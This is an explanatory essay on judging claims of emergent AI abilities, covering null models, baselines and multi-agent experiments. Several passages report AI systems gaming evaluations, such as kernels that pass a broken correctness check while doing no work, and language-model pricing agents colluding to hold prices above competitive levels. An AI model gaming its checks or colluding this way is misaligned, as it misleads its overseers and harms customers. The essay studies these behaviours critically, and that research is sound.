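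Whether an exploit counts as an artefact depends on the claim being tested. Box surfing is an artefact if the claim is that agents learned to use ramps and boxes as they would work in the real world, because it needs physics that the real world lacks. But it is direct evidence for the claim that training can uncover flaws the designers have missed. Repairing the flaw would be the wrong test of that second claim, because it would remove what the agents had found. It would be better to plant several different flaws and count how many the agents find.

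The null model for this second claim is blind search. Suppose an agent acting at random would stumble on a useful exploit once in 100 million games. Over 380 million games, the probability that it does so at least once is

1 − e^(−3.8) ≈ 0.98.

Once an accident has earned a reward, training makes it more common. The agents may well have found box surfing faster than blind search would have, but we cannot tell from the number of games alone. By contrast, an agent that finds a flaw in an unfamiliar program within a few attempts has done something blind search almost never could. That ability would also be more worrying outside the laboratory, where an intruder rarely gets millions of attempts.

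An exploit can undermine the evidence for one ability while providing some evidence for another. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write *CUDA kernels*, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The company claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code written with PyTorch, a standard software library. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outsiders could not verify the speed-ups. Sakana then admitted that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the testing code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

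Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a set of tests for such programs, describes a simple trick of this kind. A kernel that does nothing may pass if the evaluation code looks for its output in memory that already holds the right answer. Such a kernel is also extremely fast because it does no work. In other cases, a model writes a genuine kernel but never runs it, or leaves the work to existing library functions.

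The kernels that passed through a flaw in the test are no evidence that the system can write fast code. They are some evidence that it can get past a weak test, but perhaps not of much skill, because an evolutionary search keeps whatever scores best, even an empty kernel that appeared by mistake. It would be much better evidence of skill if records showed the language model describing the flaw before using it, or if the system found a different exploit after each repair.

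Language models may still be able to write good kernels. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained on 180 kernel-writing tasks, with strict checks to block known forms of cheating. The share of its kernels that were correct rose from 56% to 82%, and its kernels also ran faster on average. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies a more general safeguard to thousands of runs with three frontier models. The agents try to improve an easily computed score they can see, while the researchers also test the code on realistic tasks hidden from the agents. If only the visible score improves, the agents have probably learned to exploit the test.

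### Do pricing algorithms collude?

The simulated market with five shops resembles a real line of research. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning programs set the prices of competing firms, usually two at a time. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. They used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each action in each situation. Here an action is a price, and the situation is the firms' recent prices. After each round, the program updates one entry:

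Q_new(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q_old(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q_old(s′, a′)].

In this formula, s is the situation, a the price chosen, π the profit just earned and s′ the new situation. The last term takes the highest estimate among the prices a′ the program could set next. δ sets how much future profit counts, and α sets how far one result moves the estimate. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate. It sometimes tries a random price instead, but less often as time passes.

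Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions, so luck is an implausible explanation for the results. Prices typically settled somewhat below the *monopoly price*, which would earn the most if a single owner controlled both firms. They were well above the *competitive price*, at which neither firm could gain in a single round by changing its price alone. Collusion weakened as the number of firms rose, but it was still substantial with three or four.

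High prices are not enough to prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues explain that economists define collusion as a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes it worthwhile to keep prices high. Without such a scheme, high prices may mean that the programs failed to learn. Suppose undercutting the rival has a long-run value of 320 and keeping the price high has a value of 300. A program tries undercutting a few times while its rival happens to be experimenting with very low prices, and the poor results lower its estimate for undercutting to 290. It then keeps its price high. The program updates only the table entry for the price it chooses, so the mistaken 290 remains until it next tries undercutting at random, which happens less and less often.

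A null model, which lacks the supposed capability, can show whether the behaviour occurs without it. Calvano and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak in which Q-learning programs chose how much to produce. The programs restricted output, which raises prices, and the researchers called this collusion. But programs that had no memory of past actions, and so could not punish each other, restricted output even more. The high prices in that experiment are therefore poor evidence of a punishment scheme.

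Calvano and colleagues tested for punishment directly by forcing one program to cut its price after the programs' behaviour had settled. Its rival cut its price too, and after a limited period of punishment both gradually returned to their earlier prices. This is hard to explain if the programs had merely failed to learn that undercutting is profitable.

Critics think the result is less alarming than it sounds. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined the algorithm's inner workings in 2022 and found no immediate reason for alarm. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin studied simple learning programs that traded stored electricity, and found that apparent collusion could come from the programs trying too few alternatives rather than from sophisticated strategy.

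Both sides may be partly right. Programs can respond to price cuts and still have settled on high prices because they stopped experimenting too soon. To test how much stopping early contributes, researchers could make the programs explore for longer or add a rival trained specifically to exploit them. If prices fell sharply in either case, failed learning would explain much of the original result.

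Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that speed is another limitation. Their programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning. Even with a new price every minute, 500,000 rounds would take almost a year, although prices began to rise much earlier.

### Language models as shopkeepers

Language models do not need that much practice in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced the Q-learning programs with agents built on GPT-4 and ran each market for only 300 rounds. The agents saw both firms' past prices and their own sales and profits, and could leave written plans for themselves between rounds. The researchers instructed them to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or telling an agent that its rival was a computer.

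The researchers compared two endings to the instructions. One repeated the importance of profit and told the agent not to undermine it. The other reminded the agent that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs with each prompt, prices rose well above the competitive level, even when the prompt favoured undercutting. Prices were clearly higher with the profit prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price, so removing a cue can change how high prices go.

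Fish and colleagues also checked whether the agents were bad at setting prices. They gave GPT-4 a market with no competitor, and in all three runs it found nearly the best price within 100 rounds. The other models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, failed this test. GPT-4's success makes general incompetence a poor explanation of the high prices. However, finding the best price in an unchanging market is easier than learning how a rival will react, so the high prices in the two-firm market could still result from a failure to learn.

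Some of the agents' plans warned against starting a price war, which suggested a mechanism. But an agent's written reasons can be misleading, so Fish and colleagues tested whether they affected its prices. They reset the simulation to an earlier point, erased the agent's notes, inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars and let the agent choose again. In 3,024 such trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039, in a market where a monopolist would charge 0.92 above cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Both treatments erased the notes, so the erasure cannot explain their opposite effects.

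This is good evidence that what the agents write can influence what they do. It is weaker evidence that fear of price wars explains most of the high prices, because the effect was small and only 239 of 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war. Fish and colleagues point out that the inserted sentences had less effect on agents with the profit prompt, which may mean that these agents were already inclined to avoid price wars without writing about them.

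They also measured how each agent responded to its rival's price. With the profit prompt, their estimate was

price this round = constant + 0.484 · (own last price) + 0.103 · (rival's last price).

The positive coefficient on the rival's price fits a scheme of rewards and punishments, but the response seems too weak to deter undercutting. If a rival cut its price by 0.20 and kept it there, the agent's own price would eventually fall by 0.103/(1 − 0.484) × 0.20, or about 0.04. Under the demand formula that Fish and colleagues used, a firm that cuts its price from the monopoly level of 1.92 to 1.72 raises its profit from about 33.7 to 40.5 per round. It would still earn about 38.8 after the rival's eventual response.

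The agents might punish a sudden large cut more severely than this average suggests. But two other results also suggest that punishment doesn't fully explain the high prices. With the undercutting prompt, the response to a rival's price was only 0.022, yet the average price was 1.69, well above the competitive level of 1.47. And when an agent with this prompt faced one with the other prompt, it charged less and earned more. Forcing an agent to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, would test the strength of the punishment more directly.

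In another variation, Fish and colleagues told the agents that profit now is better than profit later. This should weaken collusion between perfectly rational firms, because they care less about future punishments. The average price in 12 runs was 1.685, almost the same as without the instruction. Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that the tendency to charge high prices is robust. It also suggests that the agents were not carefully calculating whether collusion was worthwhile.

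When the researchers moved the agents to a new task, repeated auctions between two bidders, the outcome depended on the prompt. Agents reminded that lower bids mean higher profits often bid well below what the item was worth to them, and each earned an average profit of 11.5% of that value. Agents reminded that higher bids win more often bid almost the full value and made very little profit. The behaviour carried over to auctions only under a favourable prompt, so the evidence for a general ability to collude is weaker than the pricing results alone might suggest.

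The results have held up better when researchers changed the model. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt, and the average price was 1.79, still far above 1.47. A follow-up in 2025 found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which language models that could communicate used that ability to collude.

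Other studies have looked for different kinds of coordination. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms run by language models divided a multi-product market between them without communicating directly. It also cites Affonso (2026), in which shopping platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited the biases of customers' AI agents.

Part of the remaining dispute is about the word "collusion". Fish and colleagues use it for any case in which learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to. Their evidence for this is strong, but the evidence that language models meet Calvano and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires an effective punishment scheme, is only suggestive. Customers pay the higher price either way, but the cause affects how long it will last. High prices that come from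 failed learning could disappear as soon as one firm buys a better program.

It is also unclear where the agents' caution about price wars comes from. Fish and colleagues suggest that models may learn it from public documents about competition law, including papers like theirs. The high prices would be real even if the agents were imitating what they had read, but an agent that repeats familiar business advice may behave differently in an unfamiliar market. Testing the agents in a new game with the same incentives, but without words such as "price" or "competitor", would help show whether they are repeating advice or responding to the incentives.

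### Messages that nobody uses

Apparent communication between agents needs its own null model. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two requirements for communication. *Positive signalling* means that an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, and *positive listening* means that a message changes another agent's behaviour. Most of the measures reviewed in the paper detect only signalling.

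One such measure, *speaker consistency*, calculates how much an agent's message reveals about its own next action:

SC = Σ p(a, m) · log₂ [p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m))].

The sum runs over all actions a and messages m, and p(a, m) is how often the two occur together. Suppose an agent goes left half the time and right the other half, always sending "A" before going left and "B" before going right. Its speaker consistency is 1 bit, the highest possible with two equally likely actions. An observer who saw only these messages and actions could easily conclude that the agent was announcing its plans.

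Lowe and colleagues trained agents to play simple games in which each agent chose an action and could send messages. In some cases the messages carried information about the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent or the game. The researchers attribute this to the task and the structure of the agents' networks. For instance, if the same internal calculations produce both the message and the action, the two can be correlated even without any pressure to inform the other agent.

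Researchers can solve this problem by intervening on the message. Lowe and colleagues propose a measure called the *causal influence of communication*. To calculate it, the researcher keeps the situation fixed, changes the message and records how the receiver's choices change. The result is zero if the receiver ignores the message, even if the sender uses its messages consistently. If two messages are equally common, and the receiver goes left 90% of the time after "A" and 10% of the time after "B", the result is about 0.53 bits.

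Keeping the situation fixed matters because averaging across situations can hide listening as well as exaggerate it. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully, and the other uses the announcement to choose its best reply. If the payoffs change at random each round, the best reply to "A" is left in half the rounds and right in the other half. The message and the reply then appear unrelated when the results are averaged over many rounds, although the second agent relies on the message every time.

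Success at a task that seems to require communication does not always show that agents can communicate. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of the field, describes agents with large neural networks that memorised their environment and solved the task without using language. Researchers could detect this by blocking the messages or moving the agents to a new environment.

The same approach would help with the jargon in Emergence World 2, where agents called independent reviewers "cold hands". A researcher could restart the simulation just before an agent reads the phrase and replace it with plain English in some runs and a meaningless phrase in others. If the agent acts the same way with the original and the plain English but differently with the meaningless phrase, the jargon probably had its apparent meaning for the agent. If the agent acts the same way with all three,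 the jargon may have had little effect on its actions.

### Claude's conversations with itself

A behaviour can recur reliably without revealing much new ability. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model published in May 2025, describes 200 30-turn conversations between two copies of the model. In 90 to 100% of them, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and the nature of their own existence. Many conversations then turned to spiritual themes and expressions of gratitude. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning one that conversations tend to reach from many starting points, and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

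The result is good evidence of a propensity. It recurred across many conversations, and Anthropic had also seen it in other Claude models. Even in tests where the model had a particular task or role, about 13% of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. But language models could already write about consciousness and spiritual unity when asked, so the conversations add little to what was known about the model's abilities.

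Nor does the drift require the copies to have agreed on a topic or planned where to take the conversation. In a simple null model, each turn has a 10% chance of moving the conversation to spiritual themes, and it never moves back. After 30 turns, the proportion of conversations that have reached those themes is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

The null model does not explain why the conversations drift towards spirituality rather than another topic. Researchers could investigate this by replacing one copy with a different company's model, or by opening with a more mundane topic. The null model does show why a short test can miss a strong tendency. Only 10% of the same conversations would have reached the state after one turn, and 41% after five.

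## Finding out whether the group can do what its members cannot

The two copies of Claude drifted towards spiritual themes together, but one copy could have written the same words on request. Groups of agents often behave in ways their members do not when alone, but this does not show that the group has abilities its members lack. Showing that requires a comparison that many reports of agent teams omit.

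### Separate attempts at equal cost

Suppose a hundred agents work together on breaking into a locked test server, and one of them gets in. A single agent succeeds in only 2% of attempts. If the hundred agents had never exchanged a message, and their attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success would still be

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

The break-in is therefore hardly any evidence that cooperation helped. But a tester who had tried a single agent 20 times beforehand had a 67% chance of seeing no success. If she saw none, she could easily and wrongly conclude that one agent cannot open the server but a hundred can.

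To claim a collective ability, she needs a *single-agent baseline*, which is what one agent, or the same number of agents working separately, achieves with equal resources. This includes the resources used for messages. If messaging doubles the resources each agent uses, the fair comparison is with 200 attempts without messaging, which together would succeed 98% of the time.

The two versions of the baseline can give very different results. Suppose the break-in has three steps, and an agent has a 10% chance of working out each one. A single attempt then has a 0.1% chance of success, and a hundred separate attempts have a 9.5% chance of producing at least one success. If a hundred agents instead pass on each step as soon as one of them finds it, much as OpenAI's agents exchanged messages and files during the attack on Hugging Face, they will almost certainly succeed. One agent that made a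 hundred attempts in a row and kept notes would be just as likely to succeed, but would take longer. The group therefore has an ability its members lack only if the job has a deadline, or if the notes grow too long for one agent to use.

Testers should measure the baseline rather than calculate it, because attempts by copies of one model are rarely independent. If the model always opens the same 2% of servers and never opens the rest, its average success rate is 2%, but a hundred attempts at each server will still open only 2% of them.

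Repeated attempts also help only if someone can recognise a success. It is clear whether an attempt to get into a server has worked, but someone has to choose among a hundred answers to a legal question. Voting can help with that choice. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 68% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single agent.

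### Conventions among agents with no preference

Some of the clearest evidence of new group behaviour comes from the *naming game*, in which players try to choose the same word as their partner. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 copies of a language model played it in random pairs. Each agent chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt included a description of its last five rounds and an instruction to maximise its own points. The prompt did not mention a wider population, and there was no reward for agreement across the whole group.

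All four models tested produced groups that settled on a single letter, three of them within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from all 26 letters also settled on one.

Agreement of this kind takes little ability. In a simple mathematical model of the game, agents that only keep or discard words on a list reach consensus along much the same curve. Critics have also objected that emergent behaviour in language models is "observationally equivalent to data leakage", meaning that nobody can tell it apart from a model drawing on its training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) concedes that more work is needed and points to early results on groups of different sizes. The objection has some force against the agreement itself, since scientists have written about naming games for decades and a model may have learned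 how they end.

It is less convincing against a second result. All the letters were equally good, so each should have won about equally often, but some won far more often than others. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the reason in games with only two letters, Q and M. On their first turn, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with having no preference. By the third turn, they chose it 56.3% of the time.

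The agent responded differently to mirror-image histories. If it had played M while its partner played Q, then Q while its partner played M, it chose M next 85% of the time. With the two letters swapped throughout, it chose Q only 45% of the time. The imbalance grew as agents met others who already favoured M, and M usually became the convention.

The researchers then tested how stable a convention was by adding agents that always used the other letter. In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. In the groups of language models, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. Some groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

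### How the size of a group changes its choice

A later study by some of the same researchers, which *PNAS* published in 2026, varied the number of agents. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used pairs of words with social meaning, such as "her" and "his", and four models. With 24 agents, they found three ways in which a group's choice could depart from its members' preferences:

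- *Amplification.* The group almost always chose the word its members slightly preferred.
- *Induction.* Members with no preference formed groups that reliably favoured one word.
- *Reversal.* The group settled on the word its members had initially disfavoured.

Models that behaved alike when tested individually could behave very differently in groups. Individual agents from all four models had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen or Phi agents converged on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents converged on "his".

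Larger groups were also more predictable. For each pair of words, the chance that a group would choose its favoured word grew with the number of agents until the result was certain. Certainty required only two agents in one case and about 10,000 in another.

Certainty can grow with group size even when interaction has no effect. If each agent has a 52% chance of preferring a word and the group takes a majority vote, the word wins 58% of the time in a group of 25 and more than 99.99% of the time in a group of 10,001. But such a vote cannot create a preference among neutral agents or reverse an existing one, so induction and reversal are much better evidence than growing certainty that interaction changed the outcome.

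Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to converge on "gay". A tester who stopped at groups of five would have missed this reversal. The change may be less abrupt than it seems, because a probability that rises steadily with group size has to cross 50% somewhere. However, the way groups reach agreement does differ qualitatively with group size. In a small group, a word that gets ahead by luck quickly takes over, whereas in a large one the early luck averages out and the agents' responses to their histories decide the result.

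Flint and colleagues describe the largest groups with an equation from statistical physics:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j).

Here x_k is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. The first term counts agents leaving state k, and the double sum counts those arriving. Above a critical size, the simulated groups behaved as the equation predicted. The equation also explained a few cases in which large Llama groups never agreed.

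The study simulated groups of up to a million agents without running a language model for each one. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history. With two words and a memory of five rounds, there are only 1,365 histories, so they could store all the probabilities and have simulated agents look them up. Direct runs with the models gave closely matching results.

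An ordinary single-agent test misses the group's bias because it starts with an empty memory, and the bias appears only in responses to the mixed histories that agents acquire by meeting others. But someone could collect those responses by questioning one model at a time, which is how Flint and colleagues obtained all their probabilities, and then find the group's behaviour by simulation. Quadir's claim, in announcing the study for City St George's, University of London, that "no amount of single-agent evaluation" will reveal such effects is therefore too strong.

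But nobody could do this for a realistic system. With ten words instead of two, there would be more than ten billion possible histories, and agents that exchange whole paragraphs have far more. The only practical test is to run actual groups of several sizes.

A tester also cannot assume that larger groups always agree more reliably. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues in which each agent saw everyone else's choice between two meaningless options and then chose again. Agents tended to join the majority, but groups above a certain size stopped reaching consensus. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed at 1,000, the largest group size the researchers tried. In the naming game, where agents saw only their own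 recent partners' choices, larger groups made most outcomes more certain.

De Marzo told Öz that the results show "a basic ingredient" of cooperation, but not that agents can work together on complex tasks. The same is true of the naming game. Both experiments show new collective behaviour, since agreement requires more than one agent, but neither gave the group a problem that a single agent had failed to solve.

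### Failures in agent workflows

Groups can also fail in ways that a test of one agent would miss. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 kinds of failure, from price collusion to messages that lose their meaning as agents pass them on. They repeated each experiment and changed one feature of the interaction at a time, such as who could talk to whom, while keeping the agents' roles and instructions fixed. This method makes it easier to tell whether the interaction caused a failure.

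In one experiment, agents competed for cheap computing time and could pay a fee to guarantee a place in the queue. Pairs of agents sometimes moved each other forward in the queue, delaying everyone else. In another, a moderator first opposed the majority's view but adopted it after repeated discussion. Agents also abandoned plans that met the required standards when an agent with apparent authority preferred something else.

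Teams with fixed roles did worst when their instructions were moderately ambiguous. They could follow clear instructions, and when the instructions were very vague they worked out a division of labour themselves. In between, they tried to adapt but their fixed roles got in the way.

Huang and colleagues define emergent risks as failures that nobody could predict from any single agent. Some of their examples may not qualify. A tester could show one agent a message from a supposed superior and see whether it gives up a sound plan. If it does, the tester could predict the group's deference to authority from that agent alone. The queue is a better example, because what one agent gains by paying the fee depends on what the others do.

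The paper also concludes that existing safeguards on individual agents cannot prevent these failures. Its evidence is that warnings against collusion or unfairness often had little effect while the rules still rewarded such behaviour. This evidence is a good reason to change the rules and audit the results, but it does not show that better training of individual agents would fail to help.

### Measuring coordination

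Researchers can directly measure whether the members of a group act as a unit. Suppose a lamp is on whenever exactly one of two switches is up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, one switch's position gives no information about the lamp, but the two positions together determine whether it is on. Information theorists call this *synergy*. The opposite is *redundancy*, where each part carries the same information as the others.

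*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for synergy in a guessing game. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not see each other's guesses or know how many agents there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond in the same way, the total keeps swinging past the target, so the agents need to respond differently from one another.

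One of the tests compares how well the group predicts its own future with how well its members do:

S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σₖ I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).

V_t is the group's error in round t, and X_{k,t} is agent k's guess, measured as its distance from an equal share of the target. I(A; B) is the *mutual information* between A and B, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If S is positive, the group's present error carries more information about its next error than the sum of what each guess provides alone. Short games can produce a positive S by chance, so Riedl compared the results with data shuffled to break up any coordination.

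Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first only explained the game, the second also gave each agent a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Together, the groups showed strong statistical evidence of synergy, but only about 3.5% passed the test individually at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance. The test is therefore much better at detecting coordination across many groups than in a single group, although someone investigating an episode usually needs to know whether a particular group is coordinating.

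The third prompt led the agents to take on more distinct roles and made the groups more predictable, but success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. In a further analysis, synergy and redundancy predicted success only in combination. Riedl interprets this to mean that a good team needs members who share a goal and contribute different things towards it. That fits what psychologists know about human teams, although the evidence here comes from one game.

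Riedl did not try to show that a team beats a single agent, and this game is poorly suited to showing it. One agent choosing the total by itself could halve the range with each guess and find any whole number from 1 to 1,000 in at most ten guesses. In preliminary runs, each extra member lowered a group's odds of success by about 8%, so the odds for a group of 15 were more than 60% lower than for a group of three. A group can evidently coordinate and still do worse than one of its members probably would alone.

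A group can also do better than a single agent without any synergy between its members. A hundred silent attempts, for example, are much more likely to open a server than one. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends tests like Riedl's for anyone who says that a group of agents is more than the sum of its parts. These tests help show whether the agents acted as a unit, but a claim about what the group can do still needs a baseline.

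### Where teams gain and lose

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared teams of agents with single agents across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools and total budget, so a single agent could work for longer than any one member of a team.

The table compares single agents with two kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, a coordinating agent divided the work and combined the results. The percentages are changes relative to the single agent's score.

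| Task | Single agent's score | Separate agents | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

Kim and colleagues also tested teams that debated as equals and teams that combined debate with a coordinator. Averaged over all tasks and all four team structures, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but they did far better on financial analysis and far worse on planning.

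The finance tasks are easy to divide. One agent can read news about a merger while another searches company filings and a third looks at operations. Agents that never communicated achieved about 70% of the coordinated team's gain, so most of the improvement came from working in parallel rather than from cooperation.

The Minecraft tasks show the opposite problem. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the wall, although only the third job was necessary. When the budget is fixed, every message agents send to coordinate leaves less of it for the task.

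The separate agents in this study are a weaker baseline than the hundred silent attempts at the server, because each had only a share of the budget and the program did not select the best answer. A checker that could recognise a correct answer might have improved their results considerably. On web research, debating teams did 9.2% better than the single agent and separate agents did 35% worse, but some of that gap may be due to the lack of a selection step.

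According to Kim and colleagues, adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less room for improvement to offset the burden of coordination. This threshold is only a rough guide, since it depends on an estimated effect of team size that was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and debating teams did better than single agents on the office tasks even though single agents already scored 63%. The results for software repairs and command-line tasks also come from only 20 tasks each.

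The paper also reports that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times. This is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the records of each run. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

Other work also suggests that larger teams are often inefficient. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, a 2026 study of web development, found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Science News that in many settings current agents do not work well together (*Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*). The models Kim and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may cooperate better, but they are also better alone, which raises the score a team has to beat.

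Even the finance result does not show that a team can do what its members cannot. The rise from 35% to 63% might mean only that teams succeed more reliably on tasks a single agent would sometimes get right. To test the stronger claim, researchers could collect tasks that single agents failed in all of a hundred attempts, each with the team's full budget, and give them to the teams. If the teams often succeeded, a collective ability would be by far the best explanation.

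### A community of research agents

Scientific research is harder to assess in this way because there are no known answers to check the results against. The largest experiment so far ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, an online platform where people discuss research papers. Times Higher Education reports that 936 agents exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms and published 936 studies, mostly on AI itself. The agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses within broad themes set by people. Agents typically led one study each and exchanged criticism and code with others. In the final week, one laboratory started a journal run by agents.

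The agents often corrected their own claims in public and reported negative findings as readily as positive ones, but the claim that the group can do what its members cannot depends on the quality of its research. In a blind comparison, two AI judges assessed 202 of the agents' papers against similar papers by people. The scores out of ten below come from *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026).

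| Quality | Agents' papers | People's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The gap in novelty is larger than it appears from these scores. According to Times Higher Education, 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers.

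The high scores for rigour warrant some caution, because a paper can read well and still rest on faulty code. Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* reports that the main conclusion was reversed in 77 of the 156 cases where important criticisms led to a rerun of the code and a check of the data. The proportion for all 936 papers is probably lower, because those cases involved papers that had attracted serious criticism. Soha adds that the report, dated 19 November, had not been peer reviewed, and that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened.

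These figures don't show what the community contributed, because they compare the agents' papers with human papers. The published accounts mention no control group of similar agents each working alone with the same budget. So the high rigour might come from how the models usually write papers, and the low novelty might have nothing to do with the agents' influence on each other.

Some evidence suggests that agents lack novelty outside such communities too. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors rejected both attempts. When criticised, the agents added caveats to their findings rather than trying a new approach. Tang and Yang (2026) are similarly pessimistic in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*,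 based on 37,802 research ideas that they generated with four agent frameworks and six language models. The alphaXiv agents also favoured small, freely available models and minor variations on existing tests when nobody directed them, perhaps partly because their budgets were limited.

The researchers concluded that interaction between agents was not enough to ensure rigour. The agents' journal caught more mistakes when its reviewers ran the code and examined the data than when they only read the text. A single agent can also run code, so the improvement may have come from checking rather than from having many agents. Running half the agents without chat rooms, at the same cost and with the same checks, would separate the two effects.

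## Judging future risk from what has been seen

Even a test with a thousand conversations covers only a tiny part of what an AI system will do once millions of people use it. Whoever decides whether to release the system must therefore estimate the probability of behaviour that no test has produced. Statistics offers two simple estimates, one for kinds of behaviour that nobody has thought of and one for a specific behaviour that testers looked for and did not find.

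### Counting the kinds seen only once

Suppose a tester reads 1,000 transcripts and sorts them by the kind of behaviour each one shows. Most kinds turn up many times, but 30 appear in only one transcript each. She wants to know how likely the next transcript is to show a kind she has never seen.

She can work this out by imagining that she had read the same transcripts in a random order. The last transcript would have shown her something new only if no other transcript contained the same kind of behaviour. That is true of 30 of the 1,000 transcripts, so the last one had a 3% chance of being new to her. The next transcript should have almost the same chance, because one more reading hardly changes her list. In symbols,

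M ≈ N₁ / N.

M is the missing mass, N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, and N is the number of transcripts. This is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking the Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

The estimate is rough. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its average squared error is about 0.61/N in the worst case, where N is the number of transcripts. With 1,000 transcripts, that is a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, which is large next to an estimate of 3%. In most cases the error is smaller.

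The 3% is also a total for all unseen kinds, and *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that most results on the missing mass give no probability for any one kind. But a kind with a probability of 0.3% has only a 5% chance of being absent from 1,000 transcripts, so the 3% probably consists of many rarer kinds. There might be 30 with a probability of 0.1% each, or 3,000 with a probability of 0.001% each.

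Most of these unseen kinds may be harmless, such as a new way of apologising. To estimate the chance of a new harmful kind, the tester can count just the harmful kinds she saw once. If there were two, the estimate is 0.2%, although a count of two is too small to give a precise estimate.

The result depends on how she sorts the transcripts. If she decides that 20 of her 30 rare kinds are variants of common ones, the estimate falls from 3% to 1% without any change in the system. A developer who wants a low figure could get one by using broad categories, so it is better if whoever sorts the transcripts has no stake in the result.

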